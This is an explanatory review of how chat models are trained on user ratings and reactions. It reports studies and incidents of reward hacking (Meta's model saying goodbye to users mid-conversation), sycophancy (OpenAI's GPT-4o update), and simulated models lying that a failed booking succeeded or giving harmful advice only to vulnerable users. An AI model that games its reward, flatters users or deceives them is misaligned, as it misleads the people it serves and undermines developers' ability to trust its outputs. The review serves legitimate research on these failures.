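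A customer who can't read the original language can tell whether a translation sounds natural but not whether it is accurate. Like the person asking about cake pans, they need help because they lack the knowledge that would let them judge it. The result shows that a company can have plenty of genuine customer ratings and still be unable to improve its model with them. It doesn't show that star ratings always fail, and translation is narrower than what chatbots do.

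### Who is right when users and experts disagree?

When users and annotators disagree, users may be judging badly, or the annotators' guidelines may not reflect what users want. On factual questions, the evidence mostly suggests that users are judging badly. An irrelevant citation is still not useful when a voter likes it, and a user who chose the wrong cake pan answer would presumably regret it after baking. A developer who wants accurate answers to such questions should pay someone to check them.

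The second explanation is more convincing for length, tone and level of detail. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to ignore length when ranking replies, but a user may have good reason to prefer a fuller explanation. Voters in Search Arena cared less about length when they wanted a fact, so they weren't rewarding long answers everywhere. An annotator who ignores length as instructed could therefore consistently misjudge what users find helpful.

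Annotators trained on the same guidelines may agree with each other and still misjudge what users want, so a high agreement rate doesn't show that they judge answers as users do. A more direct test would show users what the expert found and ask them to vote again. Users might well switch to the other answer after learning that a citation doesn't support its claim. If users who liked a longer explanation of limescale kept their original vote, the developer would have reason to change the guidelines.

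## What happens when a model is trained on users' approval?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chat models on ratings from their own users, and in live tests users approved of the results. But Meta's models scored lower for helpfulness and started saying goodbye to users who weren't ending the conversation. OpenAI withdrew its model within days because the model flattered users and urged them to act on impulse.

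### How Meta trained a model to earn hearts

Han and colleagues chose between hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking how well each reaction predicted whether new users would still be using Meta's chatbot in their second week, adjusting for how much they had used it on the first day. Hearts had the strongest link to continued use. But people who enjoy a chatbot tend both to leave hearts and to come back, so the link doesn't show that a model that earns more hearts will keep more users.

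Han and colleagues' reward model, trained on hearts, could usually distinguish answers that had received one from answers that hadn't. To test whether it could also predict users' reactions to a new chat model, they used it to score answers from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts during live A/B tests. Ten versions make a small sample, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80.

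Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to get hearts. A reward model can predict users' reactions well under those conditions and still predict them badly once a chat model is trained to score highly on it.

The reward model was also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped with this. Han and colleagues therefore expected the reward model to improve only tone and style, and relied on a separate safety model to protect refusals.

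The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the original model. The score weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three versions, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Each version then received at least a million live prompts.

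| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with an interval of 1% to 19%. The reward model had predicted larger gains, of about 33% and 18% respectively. The difference could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if training had raised the chat models' scores from the reward model slightly more than it raised users' approval.

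Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because only differences between a reward model's scores matter. The gap between the first and last versions was 0.25. For two answers that far apart, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one 56% of the time. For the smaller gap of 0.07, it predicts 52%. The loss was modest, and it grew with the weight on hearts.

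### Why the model kept saying goodbye

Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one, probably because a satisfied user thanks the chatbot, the chatbot says goodbye, and the user leaves a heart for the earlier help. The reward model could not separate the farewell from the satisfaction that came before it, so it gave farewells high scores.

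During training, the chat model could change its own words but not whether the user had finished, so it learned to say goodbye more often, including to people who were still talking. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. Another said hello, and the model replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

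This is reward hacking, which means raising the score a model is trained on without improving what the score was meant to measure. But goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, as sincere ones did, they would have raised the total by only about 2%. Goodbyes without the word "bye" may have added a little more.

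Most of the gain probably came from tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Developers can find unwanted goodbyes by counting how often a word appears, but it is much harder to notice when a friendly tone has begun to replace useful content.

Training a model to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The warmer models' error rate was 7.6 percentage points higher on ordinary questions, and 11 points higher when the user had stated a belief about the answer. The warmth training didn't use ratings, and Han and colleagues didn't report factual accuracy for their three versions. Still, training on hearts also made Meta's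 model warmer, so a developer who trains on them should test accuracy separately.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts and fueled their anger. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

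The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that primary signal was.

A developer can weaken one signal just by adding another. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. These scores are invented:

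| Answer | Primary reward | Predicted approval | Total with approval weighted 0.1 | Total with approval weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

The primary reward is higher for the candid answer at every weight. But at the higher weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward, so training makes the model more likely to flatter. The switch happens at a weight of about 0.29, and a developer who tested only lower weights would have no warning of it.

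### Why did the tests support release?

OpenAI's A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. Meta's test had the same weakness because it counted the hearts the model had learned to earn. An A/B test can show that users approve of a model, but the developer needs other evidence to judge whether the model deserves that approval.

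OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to go with users' reactions over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

It is uncertain how much of the problem came from the thumbs data. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and it hasn't published the weights or the A/B results. The tests of individual changes don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause either, because they didn't measure sycophancy. Retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal would show how much difference the signal made.

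OpenAI may also have used thumbs data before the April change. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. That change may therefore have used the ratings in a new way or given them a larger role.

In the same statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its longer account, published on May 2, it still called the thumbs signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over bad behavior even when A/B tests look good. Neither statement explains how to measure long-term satisfaction. OpenAI kept using users' preferences, which also help train the GPT-5 router it launched later that year.

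### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Paid annotators also reward agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of the comparisons that Anthropic bought from crowdworkers. In that analysis, whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether people preferred it. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

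The same review describes a test of 11 models on personal advice and moral conflicts. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did. In 48% of cases, they told whichever side was asking that it was right. Preference datasets also rewarded this behavior.

Sycophantic answers can be bad for the people who like them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people discussed real conflicts in their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They might well give the conversation a thumbs-up, and that rating would not show the effect on their relationship.

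Even a weak preference for agreement can affect training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question that contains a mistake, and 20 of them agree with the mistake. Training for high reward will make agreement more common if five of the ten highest-reward answers are among those 20, and rarer if only one is.

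Models already write many sycophantic answers before they learn from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training. It measured whether a model repeated the user's opinions, protected the user's self-image, or abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

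One of the largest later increases in agreement with users came from a training stage that doesn't use preferences. The model OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, and 93.5% of the time after further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes of sycophancy much earlier, in the text and example answers they choose. This is convincing for the three models they studied, but none of those models was trained on ratings from a live chat product, so we can't tell from the study what OpenAI's thumbs signal did. The conclusion also fits the theory that training amplifies sycophancy only when there are already sycophantic answers to amplify.

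### A warning from simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen when a model learns from thumbs ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Their simulated users were language models prompted to react as people might. They trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

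In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, which earned a good rating because the user hadn't yet tried to travel. In another setting, users with problems such as addiction wanted encouragement to continue, and the model learned to give it.

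When only 2% of users in the therapy setting were unusually easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognize them and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. Other users got appropriate answers, so an average across all users would hardly change and a developer could easily miss the problem.

Paid annotation offers some protection against this because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In a product, the conversation and the chatbot's memory can reveal a great deal about the user who will rate the answer.

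Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm in two ways:

- They mixed in safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- They had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter had trouble recognizing that as harmful.

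Ordinary tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models.

These experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit bad feedback. They don't show how often real users approve of answers that could harm them, which we would need to know to judge how serious the danger is. The researchers chose situations in which harmful answers would earn approval, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the model was given text describing some users as gullible, although it still learned to target such users without that description. The models are also old and small by current standards.

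### What do real users approve of?

Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for exchanges that could leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations.

The rates come from 1.5 million conversations during one week in December 2025. Some of the wording in the examples is simplified. The moderate rates are approximate because they were read from a chart Anthropic published.

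| What the exchange could distort | Example | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgments | A user relies on Claude to say who is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | Claude makes many of a user's personal decisions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

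The finding about approval comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so kinder ratings in conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

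Approval fell below average when users appeared to have adopted Claude's moral judgments or acted on its advice. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then came back to say they regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, gave more thumbs-up ratings than average.

Approval fell partly because of how the researchers found these cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. Someone who sent the message and was happy with the outcome may never have mentioned it again, so the fall doesn't show that most people who act on such advice come to dislike it. The continued approval from people with false beliefs is harder to attribute to how the cases were found, and it makes sense because they don't know that anything is wrong.

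Users saw no alternative answer, so the study can't show that they preferred the worse answer to a better one. A person looking for reassurance might also have given a candid answer a thumbs-up. The rating covers the whole conversation, which may have contained plenty of useful help. Leaving a rating also shares the full conversation with Anthropic, which may discourage people who have discussed something private from rating it.

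The classification adds more uncertainty. Over 95% of the language model's labels were within one level of a person's label, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. An error of one level could move a conversation into or out of the group whose ratings the researchers examined. An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly giving users candid or deferential answers and asking for ratings immediately and a few weeks later.

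The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. Perhaps better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people leave a thumbs-down about those. Emotional conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common in the product. A developer who trained on each month's ratings would unintentionally give such conversations more and more influence.

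### Can other objectives keep ratings in check?

Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow researchers' priorities, which may differ from those of users. Users' ratings can correct for this, and other reward models can keep the chatbot accurate and safe. This argument is reasonable, particularly for tone, where users are good judges of what they like.

In Meta's own experiment, the other training objectives limited the side effects of training on users' approval but didn't prevent them. Helpfulness and safety had most of the weight in every version, but a small weight on users' heart reactions still nearly tripled the share of answers containing "bye" and raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.4% to 12.8%. Han and colleagues consider this version a healthy balance, and a developer might accept that trade for a friendlier chatbot.

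Adding scores together allows a model to make up for a less helpful answer by earning more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they haven't tested: count the predicted hearts only when the answer is helpful enough. With h as the minimum helpfulness score, a simple version would be

reward from hearts = P(heart) if helpfulness ≥ h, and 0 otherwise

A goodbye in reply to gibberish should score below the minimum for helpfulness and receive no reward. A flattering answer might still pass, because the helpfulness score comes from annotators' choices, and annotators, like users, sometimes prefer flattery.

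Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' preferences provided the main reward. The team also built models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. It ended up using only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, which helped select good answers for the chat model to imitate. The team calls using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

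Relying on paid preferences didn't prevent overfitting. In the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When the team released that version, time and activity among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the chat model has learned to exploit the reward model. Seven of the eight released versions increased use of the product, which was the team's goal, but people may also spend more time with a chatbot that flatters them.

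A reward model trained on broader criteria may at least avoid making things worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger sets. The answers it picked were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as the average answer. Users' raw ratings would probably have favored answers that did so, so the broader training seems to have helped, but it didn't teach the reward model to avoid them.

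Some of the answers in this test don't look harmful. In one case, a tired user who had skipped lunch and had a report to finish asked Claude to decide what to do next. The answer that the researchers counted as disempowering told the user to eat something, then work for 45 minutes. The reward model scored it 0.838, compared with −0.139 for an answer that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would also prefer the first answer. Penalizing every direct instruction would make the chatbot more irritating without protecting anyone.

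Training against a specific failure may work better. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of chats where people asked Claude for guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It identified the situations that most often led to sycophantic answers and created artificial training examples from them. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other topics. Other differences between the two models may have contributed. User ratings can help identify conversations to examine, while someone other than the user decides what a good answer would have been.

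Developers could also ask for ratings later, which would be one way to act on OpenAI's promise to consider long-term satisfaction. This should help when users can see how things turned out, such as when they discover that a booking never existed or regret a message to a partner. It would help much less when someone has come to believe in a conspiracy, because the people in Anthropic's data who acted on false beliefs were still pleased with the conversation. Waiting longer won't make their ratings reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the facts.

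## Can models learn from what users write and do next?

A user's next message can show what was wrong with an answer, even if the user never presses a rating button.

Suppose the person with the kettle keeps writing, and the chatbot gives a new answer each time. The conversation could contain all five kinds of implicit feedback:

| The user writes | Kind of feedback | What a developer could learn |
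|---|---|---|
| "What removes limescale if I can't use vinegar?" | Rephrasing | The answer missed the request |
| "That won't work either." | Pointing out an error | Something is wrong |
| "One slice of lemon is too weak. Use citric acid." | Correcting an error | What a good answer would contain |
| "How much per litre?" | Asking for clarification | The answer left out the quantity |
| "Perfect, thanks!" | Praise | The last answer worked |

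Developers usually extract the feedback by giving a language model the conversation and a definition of each kind of feedback. The model labels every user message after the first, and each label applies to the answer just before that message.

A follow-up question such as "How much per litre?" is hard to interpret as feedback. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as negative feedback, because the answer should have included it. But *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts a related follow-up question as a mild sign of satisfaction, because the user stayed involved.

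### How often do users give feedback?

Four research teams have looked for feedback in WildChat, a large log of conversations with free chatbots, and their results differ widely. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations with more than one user message and found feedback in about 12.8% of them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort messages into new requests, repeated attempts and praise. Peng and colleagues used a third model, which classified 10,000 follow-up messages as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Liu and colleagues read 34 of the conversations themselves.

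The table puts these results side by side. Three of the percentages are calculated from the teams' published figures.

| Study | Who labeled the messages | Share with feedback | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers | 92% | 179 follow-up messages |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 38% | Follow-up messages |
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 18% | Follow-up messages |
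| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 12.8% | Conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5.7% | Messages |

Much of the difference comes from what each team counted as feedback. Jin and colleagues included any message that refined or clarified the original request, while Peng and colleagues at first counted only explicit feedback. When Peng and colleagues checked some of the neutral messages by hand, about 14% were related follow-up questions. Counting those as feedback would raise their share from 18% to about 29%.

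The length of conversations also affects how much feedback a sample contains. Nearly half of the follow-up messages that Liu and colleagues read in WildChat came from the fifth turn or later, and all but one of those contained feedback. In Jin and colleagues' data, repeated attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. Satisfied users tend to stop writing, so a sample with many long conversations will contain many complaints.

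The 12.8% figure may be slightly too high. It comes from adding 5,447 conversations with signs of satisfaction to 13,582 with signs of dissatisfaction, so any conversation with both counts twice.

Every team that counted both complaints and praise found more complaints. The ratio was 17 to 1 for Peng and colleagues and about 3 to 1 for Shi and colleagues, who used a broader definition of satisfaction that included humor and sharing personal details. Implicit feedback therefore mainly records failures, unlike hearts, which record only successes. Even at 5.7% of messages, implicit feedback is more than 50 times as frequent as hearts from users of Meta's chatbot.

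### How accurately do models detect it?

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini against their own labels. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. The researchers had labeled 83% of the follow-up messages in those conversations as feedback, so flagging messages at random should have been right about 83% of the time. Either the model's labels reflected a very different definition of feedback, or the 61% and 83% figures don't cover the same messages.

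GPT-4 did better when Shi and colleagues gave it more detailed definitions, nine for satisfaction and nine for dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human experts was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed with each other about as well, so some of the remaining errors come from messages that people also read differently.

Politeness is especially hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model wrote reactions of several kinds and then labeled them. It labeled about half of the politely unhappy messages, and half of the sarcastic ones, as approval.

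### Turning a complaint into a comparison

A complaint identifies a bad answer, but many training methods also need a better one. Shi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had GPT-4 write it. For the kettle conversation, their method would work like this:

1. GPT-4 flags "I said no vinegar" as dissatisfaction.
2. It summarizes the user's preference, for example "wants methods that don't use vinegar".
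3. The conversation up to the bad answer becomes the prompt, and the bad answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4 answers the same prompt again, with the summary as a hidden instruction and a reminder to be safe. This becomes the preferred answer.

This produced 20,281 comparisons. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models often failed to follow the summary, so the team discarded pairs whose preferred answer didn't match what the user wanted.

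Shi and colleagues trained three small models on the preferred answers, then on the comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, the penalty is

penalty = −ln σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

Here Δ is the change in the log probability the model gives that answer since the start of this training stage, and σ is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Both changes start at zero, where the penalty is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.31 once Δ for the preferred answer is 10 higher than Δ for the rejected one. Reducing the penalty trains the model to favor the new answer over the one that drew the complaint.

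Training that used users' complaints raised Microsoft's Phi 3 from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges how often a model's answers beat reference answers, adjusted for length. But Phi 3 also reached 32.5% without user feedback, after training on GPT-4's answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset, with GPT-4 choosing the better answer. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on users' complaints.

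The advantage over UltraFeedback also varied. Qwen 2 did slightly worse with the complaint-based data than with UltraFeedback when GPT-4 wrote the answers (39.4% to 40.6%), but clearly better when Qwen 2 wrote them (42.6% to 38.3%).

Shi and colleagues also found that when GPT-4 judged answers without a list of what the user wanted, it often preferred the one written without regard to those wishes. With the list, its choices matched the users' preferences more closely. This weakness in the judge later became central to a dispute about whether feedback helps at all.

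### Training a reward model on reactions

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions, without constructing better answers. They discarded neutral messages and sorted the rest into four levels: rejection (1), correction (2), engaged follow-up (3) and clear satisfaction (4). This gave about 186,000 labeled answers.

The reward model estimates the probability that the reaction to an answer will be above each of the first three levels, and adds these estimates to get a score:

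score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is 2.5, halfway between a correction and an engaged follow-up. Training applies a separate yes-or-no penalty to each probability, the kind Meta used for hearts. The method assumes only that the levels are in the right order, not that moving from rejection to correction is as large an improvement as moving from engagement to thanks.

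Refusals needed separate treatment because users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. A language model found 572 such complaints, only about 0.3% of the data, and the team corrected their labels. The corrections raised the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal of a harmless request, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

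On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, which test whether a reward model can ignore style and length, the larger version of the new reward model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional ones scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long but wrong answers. If so, their reactions would help correct the preference for length seen in Arena's votes. But the new model was built on Qwen3, while the conventional ones used older base models. The team didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary comparisons, so the better base model may explain some of the advantage. On a benchmark of human preferences, the new model scored 62.5%, below the best conventional model's 64.6%.

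The reward model was also useful for training. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters generated eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and DPO moved the Llama model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. The Llama model's average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when the answers were generated before training instead of during it.

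### Learning from a user's history

A user who complains about length may always want short answers. Jin and colleagues at Meta therefore had a language model summarize each user's preferences from past conversations. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to want expansive answers and 36% concise ones, so a single style would disappoint many people.

The team called its approach reinforcement learning from human interaction and tried two methods. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and the team used DPO to train it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, which needed no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary of the user's preferences chose the best and worst for training.

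An LLM judge compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, choosing the one it predicted the user would prefer. The evaluation also included two standard tests that didn't involve particular users.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model | Chosen over ChatGPT's answer, judged as the user | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
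| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |
| Scores that ignore the user's history | 47.9% | 77.0% | 64.4 |
| Scores that use the user's history | 51.3% | 77.9% | 64.3 |

Rewriting without the complaint produced most of the improvement. Adding the complaint improved results on the user-based test by another 5.7 percentage points but barely changed them on the standard tests. The user's history also helped mainly on the user-based test. Feedback seems to help most when the test measures what that user wanted.

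Ten people also compared the trained models' answers with the original Llama model's and preferred the trained models' answers more than 70% of the time. They didn't compare rewrites made with and without complaints, so their votes can't show how much the complaints contributed.

The team discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original answer, along with prompts and pairs that looked poor overall. Without this filtering, the gain on the user-based test shrank to about a tenth of its size. The reward model was trained on conventional comparisons, so the method still depended on them to decide which complaints to follow.

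Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8% after training on complaints about mathematical mistakes. In that experiment, simulated users pointed to errors that human annotators had already located. Real users who need help with a problem often can't tell which step is wrong.

### Why might complaints make a model worse?

Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of complaints can lower a model's performance. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, giving it the complaint in one version and only the original request in the other. They trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the rewrites.

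GPT-4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the test, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
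| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna ended up below its starting WildBench score of 26.0. Mistral improved greatly with or without the complaint, because it was learning from a stronger model's answers.

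Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught models to guess at wishes the user hadn't expressed. Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle and later asks about the chemistry. The rewritten answer includes the chemistry, but the training example pairs it with only the original question. A model trained on this example learns to explain the chemistry to everyone who asks how to descale a kettle. Such additions may improve answers to short, vague questions, but they are more likely to be unwelcome in WildBench, where the requests already specify what the user wants.

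Another possible explanation is that many of the "complaints" used for training were ordinary new requests. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the complaints, and it had performed poorly on their hand-labeled conversations. Rewriting an answer to satisfy a new request would make it a worse answer to the original one.

On average, prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than random prompts. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. The researchers don't report how often this happened, and in WildChat the praised prompts had the highest average quality. Still, these examples are a good reason not to reward every answer that a user praises.

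### Did the tests miss the improvement?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback does help, but that LLM judges don't detect the improvement. They tested whether a model could fix a bad answer with and without the user's complaint, but didn't train any model on the results.

In the controlled part of the study, researchers inserted four kinds of error into strong answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, they changed a database command that should delete inactive accounts so that it deleted all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong, and 95.6% when given an explanation of how to fix them.

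The team then took 1,000 complaints from real conversations:

| Model making the repair | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the fixed answer when only the complaint led to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers cases in which only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose that answer in just 34% of these cases. In the rest, it chose the other answer or called a tie.

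When the team showed the judge an original answer and the same answer with an error inserted, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did worse when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback tended to change tone, length or formatting, and the judge seems to have overvalued those changes. It also did worse on errors that a similar model couldn't fix without help, presumably because a model that can't find an error can't penalize it.

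The evidence is weaker for real conversations. The team used another prompt to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. The prompt's agreement with people was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. If many of the real answers counted as fixed were not actually fixed, the judge may have been right to reject some of them.

The success measure also favors the revisions made with feedback, because it is based on whether the answer addressed the complaint, which only the model given feedback had seen. Addressing a complaint about an inserted error makes the answer correct, but a real complaint can be mistaken, or addressing it can make the rest of the answer worse. The annotators said they couldn't rule out new problems in the revised answers.

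The 1,000 cases also came only from the 47.9% of complaints that a language model judged relevant to everyone asking the same question. A person reviewed 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them. Liu and colleagues did not filter for this, so their training data may have taught models to follow many purely personal preferences.

Biased judging is a convincing explanation for one of Liu and colleagues' results. When a reward model couldn't see the complaint, it chose the rewrite that used the complaint over the other kind only 19% of the time. Biased judging is a less convincing explanation for the lower WildBench scores, because those came from new questions that nobody had complained about, and GPT-4 graded each answer separately instead of choosing between two.

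The two studies mostly address different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give good evidence that a complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on repaired answers often failed to improve a model's responses to other people. Jin and colleagues' results fit both findings, since complaints helped most on the test based on individual users. A better experiment would train models on repairs with and without the complaint, use only complaints that apply to everyone, and have relevant experts check the new answers.

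### What should a developer infer from behavior?

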